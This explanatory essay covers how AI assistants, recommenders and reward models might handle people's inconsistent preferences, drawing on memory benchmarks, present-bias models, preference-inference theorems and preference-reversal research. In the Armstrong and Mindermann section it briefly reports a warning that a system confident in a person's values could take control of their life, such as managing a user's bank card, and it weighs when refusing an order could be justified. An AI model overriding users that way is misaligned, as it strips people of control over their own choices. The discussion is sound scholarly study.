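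Annotators split the ideal answer to each question into its smallest separate points. A language model then gives the assistant 0, 0.5 or 1 for each point, and the score is the average. If the takeaway user asked, "Do I order takeaway on weekdays?", the points might be that the user ruled it out in January, that they asked for it in March, and that the two statements conflict. An assistant that mentioned only the March request would score one-third.

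Overall scores on BEAM have risen quickly. On the 10-million-token conversations, the memory method that Tavakoli and colleagues proposed scored 26.6, while Scroll, the system Lin, Ang and colleagues present in *Context as an Environment* (2026), scored 73.1. Scroll keeps the full history outside the model's context and lets the model write code to search it. Scores for contradictions may be rising more slowly than overall scores. Lin and colleagues list an overall score of 48.6 for Mem0 on the same conversations, well above its 32.5 for contradictions.

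Every contradiction question in BEAM involves a planted contradiction, so an assistant that sees conflicts everywhere isn't penalized on those questions. *TWIST* (Panda, 2026) proposes a benchmark that also counts false alarms. In one example, Caroline says she would "never move back to Europe" and, thirteen sessions later, mentions that she has started applying for jobs in Stockholm. A good system should connect the two remarks, but it should stay quiet if she only says that she misses Sweden sometimes. It should also stay quiet if a speaker openly acknowledges the change, so a user who says "I know what I told you in January, but order the noodles" shouldn't get a question.

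Panda has so far run only one of four planned tests, in which a system reads a draft message and decides whether it contradicts what the recipient has said before. Some of the 161 drafts do, some plainly don't and some only look as if they do. Simple retrieval systems, which look up passages similar to the draft and give them to a language model, caught between 76% and 97% of the real contradictions, depending on the model. They also raised false alarms on 16% to 43% of the drafts that only looked contradictory. Another system, already in use and designed to keep memories coherent, almost never raised a false alarm but caught only 42% of the real contradictions. Panda works for MindTwin, which makes a memory product that vets drafts in this way, though neither approach performed well.

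When Panda gave the models the relevant passages directly, they caught every contradiction. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be finding the right passages, so better search should help.

False alarms do more damage in daily use than in tests, where real conflicts are probably more common. Suppose 100 requests seem to conflict with something in an assistant's memory, but only 10 really do. An assistant that catches 90% of real conflicts and wrongly flags 30% of the other requests will ask 36 questions, 27 of them pointless. An assistant that catches 42% and wrongly flags 2% will ask about six questions, only about two of them pointless, but it will miss about six real conflicts.

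### What a question costs

People get tired of questions. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's main experiment, participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they faced one for a given rule and 40% the last time, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version, where people had more conflicts to review, the share left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%. A user who gets a question every evening will probably start tapping whichever button dismisses it, and the assistant will record those taps as considered decisions.

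Users can also dislike being asked. If someone asks for noodles after a bad day and the assistant quotes their New Year's resolution back to them, with its date, they may feel watched and stop telling the assistant things. The feeling is likely to be stronger if the old statement was about drinking or an ex-partner.

The wording of the question can push the answer in either direction. "Do you want to break your rule?" and "Do you want to make an exception tonight?" describe the same order, but the first makes it sound like a failure. A company that earns a commission on each meal has a reason to prefer the second. A fairer question would quote both statements with their dates and let the user change either one or leave the conflict alone, as the experiments did. The quotations must also be accurate. People sometimes defend a choice they never made, an effect called choice blindness, so a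 user may not notice when the assistant has misquoted the rule.

Asking at 10 pm does little about temptation, because the user is hungry when they answer. The assistant can partly avoid this problem by splitting the question. It only needs to know then whether to place the order, and it can wait until breakfast to ask whether the user wants to keep the rule.

Sometimes the user isn't there to answer. An agent that books travel overnight can wait, but the fare may go up in the meantime. It could instead take a step that is easy to undo, such as holding a seat, and put the question at the top of its morning report. An assistant could also ask before a conflict arises. When the user set the takeaway rule in January, for example, the assistant could have asked what to do if they later wanted an exception.

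### When asking is worth it

A simple rule combines these considerations. The assistant should ask if

p × q × L > c

Here p is the probability that the request conflicts with something the user still wants, and q is the probability that seeing both statements would change the user's decision. L is the harm that remains if going ahead was wrong and the user has undone whatever they can, and c is the burden of the interruption. L is higher when the stakes are high and lower when the action is easy to reverse.

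For the first takeaway order in March, p might be 25%, the share of questions that are useful when the assistant flags too much. The students in Benjamin and colleagues' study revised 46% of their inconsistent answers, so 50% is a reasonable guess for q, though those answers were about investing for retirement and the rate may not carry over to takeaway orders. If a regretted order costs the user $16 in money and annoyance, the expected benefit of asking is 0.25 × 0.5 × $16 = $2. If an interruption costs $0.50, the benefit is larger than the cost, so the assistant should ask.

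Suppose the user replies that the rule doesn't apply after late shifts. The following Tuesday they work late and order again, and p drops to perhaps 5%. The expected benefit of asking is now $0.40, so the assistant should place the order without comment. The first question was worth more than the estimated $2, because its answer also covers these later evenings.

Reversibility can change the result even on the first evening. If the restaurant allows free cancellation for ten minutes, L might fall to $3 and the expected benefit of asking to about $0.38. The assistant can then place the order and show a short notice with the January rule and a cancel button. But for a non-refundable $2,000 flight, the expected benefit of asking is $20 even if the chance of a real conflict with an old travel preference is only 2%.

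Each question a user answers in a day makes the next one more of an imposition, so the fourth question of the evening should usually wait until morning. A user who said "don't let me" has in effect agreed to at least one interruption, so asking them is less of an imposition than asking a user who only mentioned once that they were trying to eat less takeaway.

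## The case for inferring a stable preference underneath

Asking people what they prefer works badly at scale. A recommender system that picks hundreds of videos a week can't ask about each one, and the developers of a reward model rarely get to question the annotators. Both the system and the developers have only a record of choices, some of which conflict. People who favor inference think the record may be enough, because someone with stable values can still choose inconsistently if a bias affects their choices. A system with an accurate model of the bias can correct for it, just as a shopkeeper who knows that the scales read 50 grams too high can subtract 50 grams from each reading.

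On this view, the takeaway user has wanted to eat less takeaway since January, and the assistant should hold back the order even though the user is asking for noodles.

### How fixed values produce a reversal

Economists often describe present bias with a model called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. At time t, a person ranks plans by

U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + ...)

Here u_t is the benefit the person gets at time t, u_{t+1} is the benefit one period later, and so on. The factor δ stands for ordinary patience and shrinks a benefit a little more with each period of delay. For somebody with present bias, the factor β is below 1 and shrinks every future benefit by the same proportion, however long the delay.

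Suppose a viewer is choosing between a documentary and a thriller. The documentary's benefit is 10 and comes after viewing, when the viewer is glad to have learned something. The thriller's benefit is 7 and comes during the film. For simplicity, let δ be 1 and β be 0.6.

| Choosing for | Documentary | Thriller | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next week | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 | Documentary |
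| Tonight | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 7 | Thriller |

The viewer values the films the same in both rows. The choice flips because tonight the thriller's benefit is immediate, so it isn't multiplied by β. This happens whenever β is below 0.7, since 7 is 70% of 10. With a β of 0.8, the viewer would choose the documentary tonight as well, because it would be worth 8 to the thriller's 7. Ordinary impatience can't cause the flip, because under δ alone an extra day's wait reduces a benefit by the same proportion whether the wait comes tomorrow or next month.

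A system can also use the model to infer the viewer's preferences from the two choices. Given a β of 0.6, the choice for next week implies that the documentary is worth more to the viewer than the thriller, and tonight's choice implies that the thriller is worth more than 0.6 times the documentary. If the documentary is worth 10, the thriller must be worth between 6 and 10.

### Learning the values and the bias together

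In practice, the system isn't given β, so it has to estimate both the bias and the values from the same choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) shows how this can work. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring a person's goals from their behavior. Most of these methods treat any departure from the best choice as random error, which goes wrong when the errors are always in the same direction. Under such a method, someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit will look like someone who wants to smoke.

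Evans and colleagues start from a large set of possible people. Each has particular values, beliefs about the world, a strength of discounting and an amount of random error in their choices. For each possible person, the system calculates how likely that person would have been to do what the real one did. It then applies Bayes' rule:

P(person | choices) ∝ P(choices | person) × P(person)

To apply the rule to the film example, suppose the probability of each choice depends on the gap in value between the two options, according to the same formula that turns rewards into probabilities in RLHF. The present-biased viewer picks the documentary for next week with probability 86%, because the gap is 1.8, and the thriller tonight with probability 73%, because the gap is 1. This viewer makes both choices 63% of the time. An unbiased viewer who likes the thriller better, by 8 to 7, picks it tonight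 just as often but picks the documentary for next week only 27% of the time, and so makes both choices about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of viewer seemed equally likely at first, the odds are now about 3 to 1 in favor of present bias. If the same pattern appears three weeks in a row, they are about 32 to 1.

Evans and colleagues also distinguish sophisticated agents, who foresee their own bias, from naive agents, who don't. They place both in a small grid of streets with two branches of a donut store, a vegetarian cafe and a noodle shop. Donuts, like the thriller, give most of their benefit at once. Alice, who is naive, sets out for the cafe by the shortest route, but it passes a donut store and she goes in. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store.

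If Alice liked donuts best, she would have gone to the nearer branch, so her detour suggests that she values the cafe more. But she can't value it very much more, or she would have walked past the donuts. The alternative is that she chooses almost at random. Beth's route is more ambiguous, because it also leads past the noodle shop. If the shop is closed, she may have been heading there without knowing that, and then settled for the cafe.

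To check whether these inferences are sensible, Evans and colleagues asked people to make them too. In one experiment, 120 participants saw the person go to the cafe on two earlier trips, then rated explanations of Alice's or Beth's route. They rated giving in to temptation and avoiding it highest. In another, 71 participants saw one of the routes without the earlier trips and wrote their own explanations. The participants and the model agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation, but both ranked false beliefs and ordinary likes above temptation. So when the takeaway assistant has only two conflicting requests to go on, temptation shouldn't be its default explanation.

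The last experiment came closest to the question of values. Fifty participants saw a person make three trips, two of which ended at the donut store and one at the cafe, and said which place the person preferred. The model put the probability that the person preferred the cafe at 59%, and 54% of participants chose the cafe, give or take 7 percentage points. Because that range includes an even split, the result is weak evidence that people infer a preference for the cafe despite the donut store visits, but stronger evidence that many people don't simply count visits.

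Alice and Beth are drawings on a grid, so they have no real preferences to check an answer against. The experiments show that the model's inferences roughly match people's, but people may make the same mistakes. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human guesses.

### Why act on the inferred preference?

Even with a good estimate of the viewer's values, we still need a reason to follow them instead of tonight's choice. The economist John Harsanyi offered one. He distinguished the preferences people show in their choices and statements from their informed preferences, which resemble the "ideally considered" preferences of a calm, careful and fully informed person. He held that a person's good depends on the informed preferences, and that people's choices matter mostly as evidence of them.

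This fits many cases very well. Someone with a peanut allergy who orders a dish without knowing it contains peanuts doesn't have an informed preference for it. The film example fits less well because the viewer knows everything relevant about both films, so the argument has to rest on the claim that wanting something now puts people in an unfit state of mind. It is also not obvious, if what is good for people is getting what they want, why a preference they would have in better conditions should count at all, let alone outrank the one they have.

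Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, take a more cautious route. They don't try to find out what lies behind a choice. They look for the comparisons on which a person's choices never conflict, and let only those count. Their main criterion is:

x P* y if and only if the person never chooses y when x is also available

Under Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, P*, x ranks above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the "ancillary conditions". These are features of the situation, such as the time of choosing or the order of a list, that may affect the choice but that an outside planner should treat as irrelevant. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* rankings never form a cycle, however erratic the choices. P* also never ranks an option the person has chosen from a menu below another option on that menu, and no other criterion with that property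 can rank more pairs of options.

The viewer picks the documentary for next week and the thriller for tonight, so P* ranks neither above the other. The documentary would rank higher only if its value were more than about 11.7, because only then would 0.6 times that value exceed the thriller's 7 tonight. P* does rank the documentary above a shopping channel if the viewer never picks the channel when the documentary is available. A recommender could safely use P* to drop the shopping channel, but not to make the harder choice between the documentary and the thriller.

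P* is even less useful for longer delays. Bernheim and Rangel show that, for somebody with present bias, one plan counts as better than another only if it still comes out ahead when its benefits are multiplied by β once for every period of delay. If the periods are days and β is a mild 0.95, a benefit 30 days away in that plan counts for about 21% of its value. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the criterion may help with short-term procrastination but not with saving for retirement.

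The criterion might be sharper if some choices didn't count. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices made by people who misunderstood their options. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. That choice isn't evidence that the visitor wants to be hit by a car. But the viewer who picks the thriller understands the options. One could argue that the viewer thinks more clearly a week ahead, or that people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is close. Bernheim and Rangel argue that the choices themselves can't settle this. Asking the viewer which choice should count doesn't settle it either, because the viewer has to answer as far ahead of the evening as when choosing for next week.

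They also consider keeping only those choices in which someone commits to a whole plan at once. The best plan is then the one that looks best to the person at the earliest moment, since people can't choose their own past and so their later choices never show how they would rank the whole plan by then. This would favor the documentary if the record starts last week, and the thriller if it starts tonight. For the takeaway user, it would favor the January preference mainly because it came first.

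### Behavior alone can't separate values from biases

A shopkeeper can find the error in a set of scales by weighing something whose weight is already known, but we have no preference known in advance to check a person's choices against. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a formal version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as two parts. The reward function R holds the person's values, and the planner p contains all their rationality and biases and turns values into behavior. If π is what the person would do in every possible situation, then p(R) = π. An observer who knows π has to work out both p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behavior and any values, some planner produces that behavior from those values. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner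 that produces π whatever values it receives.

At least four accounts fit the viewer's two choices:

| Account | Value of documentary and thriller | How the viewer chooses | For next week | For tonight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | 10 and 7 | Multiplies delayed benefits by 0.6, takes the higher | 6 beats 4.2 | 7 beats 6 |
| Tired viewer, no bias | 8.8 and 7 when rested, 6 and 7 when tired | Takes the higher | 8.8 beats 7 | 7 beats 6 |
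| Pure habit | 0 and 0 | Plans documentaries, watches thrillers | Documentary | Thriller |
| Reversed values | -10 and -7 | Multiplies delayed benefits by 0.6, takes the lower | -6 is below -4.2 | -7 is below -6 |

The tired viewer expects to be rested next week but is tired tonight. A documentary takes effort, so it is worth less on a tired evening. This viewer makes no mistake, and the differences in value between the films are the same as for the present-biased viewer, 1.8 and 1. The two accounts therefore predict the choices with the same probabilities, 86% and 73%. Under Bayes' rule, the choices favored present bias over a plain liking for thrillers, but they don't change the odds between present bias and tiredness, however many weeks of viewing the system records.

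We can adjust the no-bias account to answer the objection that somebody who is tired every Friday should have noticed by now. Perhaps the viewer enjoys having a documentary lined up, so planning to watch it has its own value. The theorem guarantees that some such adjustment always exists, even for an observer who knows what the viewer would do in every situation.

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that choosing the simplest makes the problem worse. A program for the habit account needs little more than a copy of the behavior. A sensible account of a real person has to include much more, such as why an irrelevant number sways what they would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. The reversed account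 is about as simple as the sensible one, since it only adds two minus signs. The claim that a sensible account needs a longer program is a conjecture, and the rest of the argument assumes a reasonable choice of programming language, but the case against relying on simplicity is strong.

Whether a system helps the viewer by getting them to watch the documentary tonight depends on which account is correct. It makes them better off by 3 if the present-bias account is correct and worse off by 1 if they are tired. It would make them worse off by 3 if the reversed account were correct. Nobody believes the reversed account, but that is because people already assume that others usually try to get what they like, not because of the viewer's choices.

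Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that a system confident about someone's values, and equally confident that the person pursues them badly, has a reason to take control away from that person. Their formal model has no term for a person's interest in running their own life. The takeaway assistant could infer that the user gives in on Tuesdays and start managing the user's bank card.

### Is there anything underneath?

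Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people have values and doubt only that behavior can reveal them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that people always have coherent preferences to reveal. They criticize "preference purification", the practice of treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing what the person would have chosen without them. They think it relies on an odd picture of people as perfectly rational agents inside a shell of faulty psychology. Economists who use this picture study the shell in detail but never explain how the agent inside comes to have consistent preferences.

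In a well-known experiment, students who were given a coffee mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Losing a mug seems to feel worse than failing to gain one, but that hardly seems a good reason to double the price. Still, it doesn't follow that either figure is the true value. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as picking the more expensive of two tariffs for identical electricity. Price gives an objective ranking of the tariffs, but there is no similar ranking for mugs or cake.

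In Infante and colleagues' central argument, an ordinary man in a cafeteria picks cream cake if the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit if the fruit is. To nudge him towards the choice that is better by his own judgment, Thaler and Sunstein would need to know what he would pick with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues therefore imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of these but is otherwise exactly like the man. SuperReasoner knows what the cake would do to his arteries and how much he would enjoy it, but reason may still not settle which matters more. He also feels the man's pull towards whatever is at the front. If he follows it, he breaks no rule of good reasoning, so his choices can depend on the display too.

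A defender could insist that a fully rational person must rank every pair of options. But SuperReasoner would then have to make up a ranking wherever his reasons didn't settle which option was better, and the cafeteria couldn't know which ranking he would make up. It would be strange to say that the ordinary man already had that ranking.

Another defense identifies the inner agent with the slow, reflective side of the mind, and the shell with the fast, automatic side. Infante and colleagues reply that the fast side evolved first, and that the slow side may have developed to help it with difficult problems. They see no particular reason to expect the slow side to have a complete set of preferences of its own.

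The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose work Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticize, answered them in the same journal. In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) separates and questions three complaints: that purified preferences have no basis in psychology, that there is little evidence about them, and that policy should make it easier for people to choose rather than satisfy their purified preferences. In their response, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack.

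The critique is most convincing when the choice is swayed by how options are displayed or worded, and less convincing when it is swayed by temptation. Even Infante and colleagues say that a model with two conflicting systems may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try to quit and fail. The takeaway user falls somewhere between these cases. "Don't let me" suggests a real conflict with temptation, but one sentence from January hardly proves that the user has a complete and consistent view about noodles.

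Infante and colleagues also propose a more modest use of the same methods, which they call regularisation. For example, a doctor may have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers contradict each other. The doctor needs one consistent set of preferences, and can adjust the answers until they fit a standard model of decisions. This is acceptable as long as the doctor doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted. Fitting a reward model to contradictory judgments is similar. Developers need a single number for each response, and that number can be useful even if no annotator had it in mind.

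### What extra assumptions and data can buy

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think inferring preferences is hopeless. People judge each other's wishes and weaknesses all the time, and they often agree. Behavior alone can't produce that agreement, so people must share some assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and want to find the smallest set that would let a system infer the rest.

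If a viewer has present bias, fairly few stable preferences could explain their choices. If the bias affects only immediate benefits, choices made a week ahead are free of it, so a system can read the viewer's ranking directly from those choices. It can also estimate the bias. Suppose the documentary ties with a thriller worth 10 when the viewer chooses for next week, but with a thriller worth 6 when they choose for tonight. The ratio of 6 to 10 gives a β, the weight on delayed benefits relative to immediate ones, of 0.6. Field studies of film choices and social media feeds have looked for this gap between planned and immediate choices.

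These comparisons still can't rule out tiredness, but the system might do so by asking on Monday which film the viewer wants on Friday "if you've had a long day". A viewer whose values depend on tiredness should pick the thriller, and one with present bias should still pick the documentary. This assumes that rested people can imagine being tired.

Surveys after the event provide another kind of evidence. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform's user as an impulsive system and a forward-looking one, and argues that even small amounts of additional data could help platforms apply such models. It compares a platform to a host who keeps refilling a bowl of potato chips because the guests keep eating them. The host could simply ask the guests what they want. If viewers often say the next morning that they wish they had watched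 something else, tiredness becomes a less likely explanation. But the designer has to decide that the morning answer outranks the evening choice. The paper makes the same decision openly by treating the forward-looking system's preferences as the user's actual ones.

Other people's choices can help when one person's record is short. A platform might estimate a typical β from thousands of viewers and use it as a starting point for a new viewer. Bernheim and Rangel similarly suggest substituting the choices of otherwise similar people when nearly all of a person's own choices are unreliable, as in severe dementia. Similar people may have the same bias, though, so adding more of them makes the estimate more precise but not necessarily more accurate.

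Sometimes it would help to see how the decision-maker reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand. She stays in. She may want Bob's money and think she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the only hand that beats hers. Nobody can read a human viewer's reasons directly, but if Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she was estimating the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided the labels in the code meant what they seemed to mean.

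More recent work assumes that people get better at choosing over time, rather than that they already choose well. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who tries to infer what rewards someone is after by watching them learn to act in an unfamiliar environment. In one version, the learner's average loss compared with the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. In the other, the learner gradually settles into a pattern that favors better options but keeps some randomness. For each version, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove either that particular inference methods have guarantees or that no such guarantee is possible. This approach suits a new cook or a new driver, whose later choices are better evidence of their goals than their early ones. It suits present bias less well, because a viewer can keep picking thrillers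 over documentaries for twenty years without improving.

A system can act on an inference without being certain of it. Suppose a designer considers only present bias and tiredness, and ignores the habit and reversed accounts. Suggesting the documentary tonight gains 3 if the viewer is biased and loses 1 if the viewer is tired, so it is worthwhile if the chance of bias is above 25%. If the suggestion also irritates the viewer, which subtracts 1 in either case, the threshold rises to 50%. Refusing to play the thriller would irritate the viewer far more and restrict their freedom, so it would need correspondingly better evidence.

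The takeaway assistant has better evidence than the film recommender, because the user said in January what they wanted the assistant to prevent. But the user may have worked late and never meant the rule to cover such evenings. A twenty-minute wait is a minor inconvenience if they did work late, and it gives them a chance to reconsider if they are just tempted. Refusing the order makes sense only if the assistant has good reason to rule out late work, and checking the user's calendar might help more with that than another year of takeaway orders.

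## The case that there is often no settled preference to find

If the takeaway user has never made up their mind, checking a calendar to see whether they worked late won't reveal what they want. Infante and colleagues used an imaginary man in a cafeteria to argue that people may have no settled preference. Psychologists had found evidence for this decades earlier, in people who ranked two gambles one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when pricing them.

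### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male students to choose between imaginary bets. Each pair contained a safe bet, which would probably win a modest amount, and a long shot, which might win a large one. One pair was:

| | If it wins | If it loses | Average result |
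|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of gaining $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of gaining $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

About an hour later, the students saw the bets again, one at a time. They imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. A student who would rather play the safe bet should ask more for it. The students had chosen the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they asked more for the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. When they had chosen the long shot, they asked more for the safe bet only 6% of the time.

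The students didn't seem indifferent. They had rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and the ratings were about as high for choices they later contradicted as for the rest.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether random error could explain the results. Suppose a student prefers the safe bet with probability p, and the choice and the prices are both imperfect reports of that one preference, with independent errors. Let a be the share of cases in which the safe bet wins on both measures and d the share in which the long shot does. Let b be the share in which students choose the safe bet but price the long shot higher, and c the share with the opposite reversal. Then:

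p(1 - p) = (ad - bc) / ((a + d) - (b + c))

In the first experiment a was 8.5%, b 42.5%, c 3.1% and d 45.9%, so the right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 - p) cannot exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits. The nearest is p = 0.5, which would make the two reversals equally common, but one was about fourteen times as common as the other. The usual reward-model formula also assumes one underlying strength of preference plus random error, so this result counts against it too.

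Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting down too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In a second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, the amounts people could lose strongly affected which bet they chose but not which they priced higher. The amounts they could win affected the prices but not the choices.

In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money and gave every answer three times. They were reminded of their earlier answers before giving the last one. Six always priced the long shot higher when they had chosen the safe bet, and five sometimes did.

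Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) also reports reversals among gamblers at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. In one pair of bets, both were worth nine chips on average, and people chose each about equally often. Yet 87% of those who chose the safe bet set a higher selling price on the long shot.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) set out "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen possible flaws in the earlier experiments, including that psychologists had run them, which might have made participants behave oddly. They offered special incentives, let people say they were indifferent, checked whether people were setting high prices as a bargaining tactic, and had economists run the sessions, but the preference reversals still occurred. Other economists raised the stakes or put the cash on the desk in front of the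 participant, and still found many reversals. The reversals disappeared only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, such as the one Chu and Chu ran. That shows people can learn to be consistent, but not that they had a consistent ranking beforehand.

### What goes wrong in a reversal

There are two ways to explain a reversal. The person's preferences may be circular, or the ranking may depend on whether the experimenter asks for a choice or a price. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman (1990) separated these explanations by adding a sum of cash. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $6. The experimenter then offers a choice between each bet and $5:

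| Long shot or $5? | Safe bet or $5? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $5 | Circular preferences |
| $5 | $5 | Long shot priced too high |
| Long shot | Safe bet | Safe bet priced too low |
| $5 | Safe bet | Both prices wrong |

Only 10% of the reversals were circular. In the other 90%, people's prices disagreed with their choices, and nearly two-thirds of all reversals came from people pricing the long shot higher than their choices implied. As Slovic points out, this doesn't mean that the choices show the true preference and the prices don't.

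The same team found reversals without any gambling. They offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. In a direct choice, 74% took the earlier payment, but when people named the smallest immediate sum they would accept instead of each payment, 75% put a higher value on the later one. An economist would judge these people impatient from their choices alone but patient from their prices alone. Present bias can't explain the difference, because the delays were the same in both tasks. A system that assumes present bias may therefore attribute the difference to the person when it comes from how the question was asked.

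Questions about public policy produce similar results. When people chose between two road safety programs, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programs with one figure missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives. Slovic and his colleagues think people give extra weight to the most important feature when they choose, partly because it gives them a good reason for their choice. If so, annotators who compare two answers may give more weight to accuracy, and less to length or tone, than annotators who score each answer separately.

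### Preferences people build when asked

Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference as they answer. He borrows a joke about three baseball umpires from Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler. One umpire calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the research best fits the third umpire.

His claim covers options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments, not familiar ones such as noodles. The takeaway user probably knows how much they like noodles, but may never have settled how much a resolution about the whole year should count against one bad evening. They think of health and money when asked about their habits, and of dinner when the fridge is empty at 10 pm. Both answers can be sincere without either being the one they "really"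 hold.

If asking a question helps form the preference, whoever asks it is partly responsible for the result. Slovic cites advice he and two colleagues gave to designers of surveys about the value of nature. The designers should work "not as archaeologists" but "as architects", breaking a hard question into parts and helping people combine them in a way they can defend. The philosopher Douglas MacLean concluded that doctors who explain the options and ask patients to decide are helping to construct the patients' preferences, and that they have to do this consciously without dominating the patient. He offered no simple rules for this. An assistant that asks the user whether to keep the January rule has the same problem.

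### Answers with no view behind them

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse described survey answers that involved even less thought than constructed preferences, which people form by weighing at least something. He used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same political questions up to three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

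Over three interviews, people's first and second answers predicted their third answers about equally well. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their second answers should have predicted the third better. Converse proposed that one group held fixed opinions and everyone else answered at random. For example, if 30% have fixed opinions and the other 70% pick one of two sides at random each time, 65%, or 13 in 20, will take the same side twice.

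This model almost perfectly fitted the answers to a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. Fewer than 20% of the electorate seemed to have a real opinion on it. The model fitted answers to other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small group who had really changed their minds.

Later critics argued that badly worded questions could also produce unstable answers. Converse had already checked for this by looking at people who had raised a subject themselves elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the standard question on that subject were much more stable, which suggests that the wording worked well enough for people who had a view.

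### Four kinds of annotation

Somebody who clicks "response A is better" may have as little behind the click as Converse's respondents had behind their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore want developers to sort annotations into their four categories before working out how to combine them:

| Category | What is behind the answer | Example | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Nothing, except that the task requires an answer | Choosing between two routine greetings | Exclude it or give it less weight |
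| Constructed preference | A judgment based on whatever stands out at the time | Finding a neutral reply balanced one day and evasive the next | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A fault in the task or in how somebody did it | Misreading which response to rate | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not fully formed | Consistently disliking flattery | Train on it, and represent real differences between people |

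Developers can sort the answers by showing an annotator the same item weeks later, rewording it, swapping the order of the responses, or asking several questions about the same value. A genuine preference should mostly survive all four tests, but so will some misunderstandings. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will answer consistently, but about something the developers didn't ask. To catch this, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators or comparing how different groups respond to related items.

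The boundary between non-attitudes and constructed preferences is less firm than it looks in the table. Both kinds of answer vary, and Ghafouri and colleagues tell them apart by asking whether the content gives a plausible basis for a preference. People can judge that differently. A developer may think nobody could care about greetings, while an annotator who used to work on a hotel reception desk cares a lot. Whether the annotator's answer gets thrown away depends on this judgment.

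Discarding answers can also change the values the model learns. In one dataset, the less consistent annotators tended to rate prompts as less harmful, so removing their answers would make the remaining judgments stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting answers this way produces better reward models.

### Aiming at a role instead

Developers may sort their annotations carefully and find that few express settled preferences, but they still have to train the assistant towards something. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target. People build their preferences from reasons and values, and some of those values have no common scale. Developers who use a single reward number assume that the person has already traded these values off against each other. The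 paper accepts this assumption for narrow tasks where people are willing to make the trade, but not for an assistant that deals with a user's whole life. It also says it is unclear what it would mean to match someone's preferences when those preferences change or conflict across contexts.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles. A system with a narrow job would follow the standards of that job, and a general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards.

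In training, this would change the question annotators answer. Someone rating a customer-service bot might enjoy a sarcastic reply more but judge a polite one more appropriate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that current training methods don't distinguish between these two judgments.

For the takeaway order, a standard might require the assistant to mention the user's standing instruction once and then do as the user asks. The assistant could follow this standard without knowing whether the user was tempted or had changed their mind. Users could read the standard before giving the assistant any instructions, and an auditor could check whether the assistant had complied.

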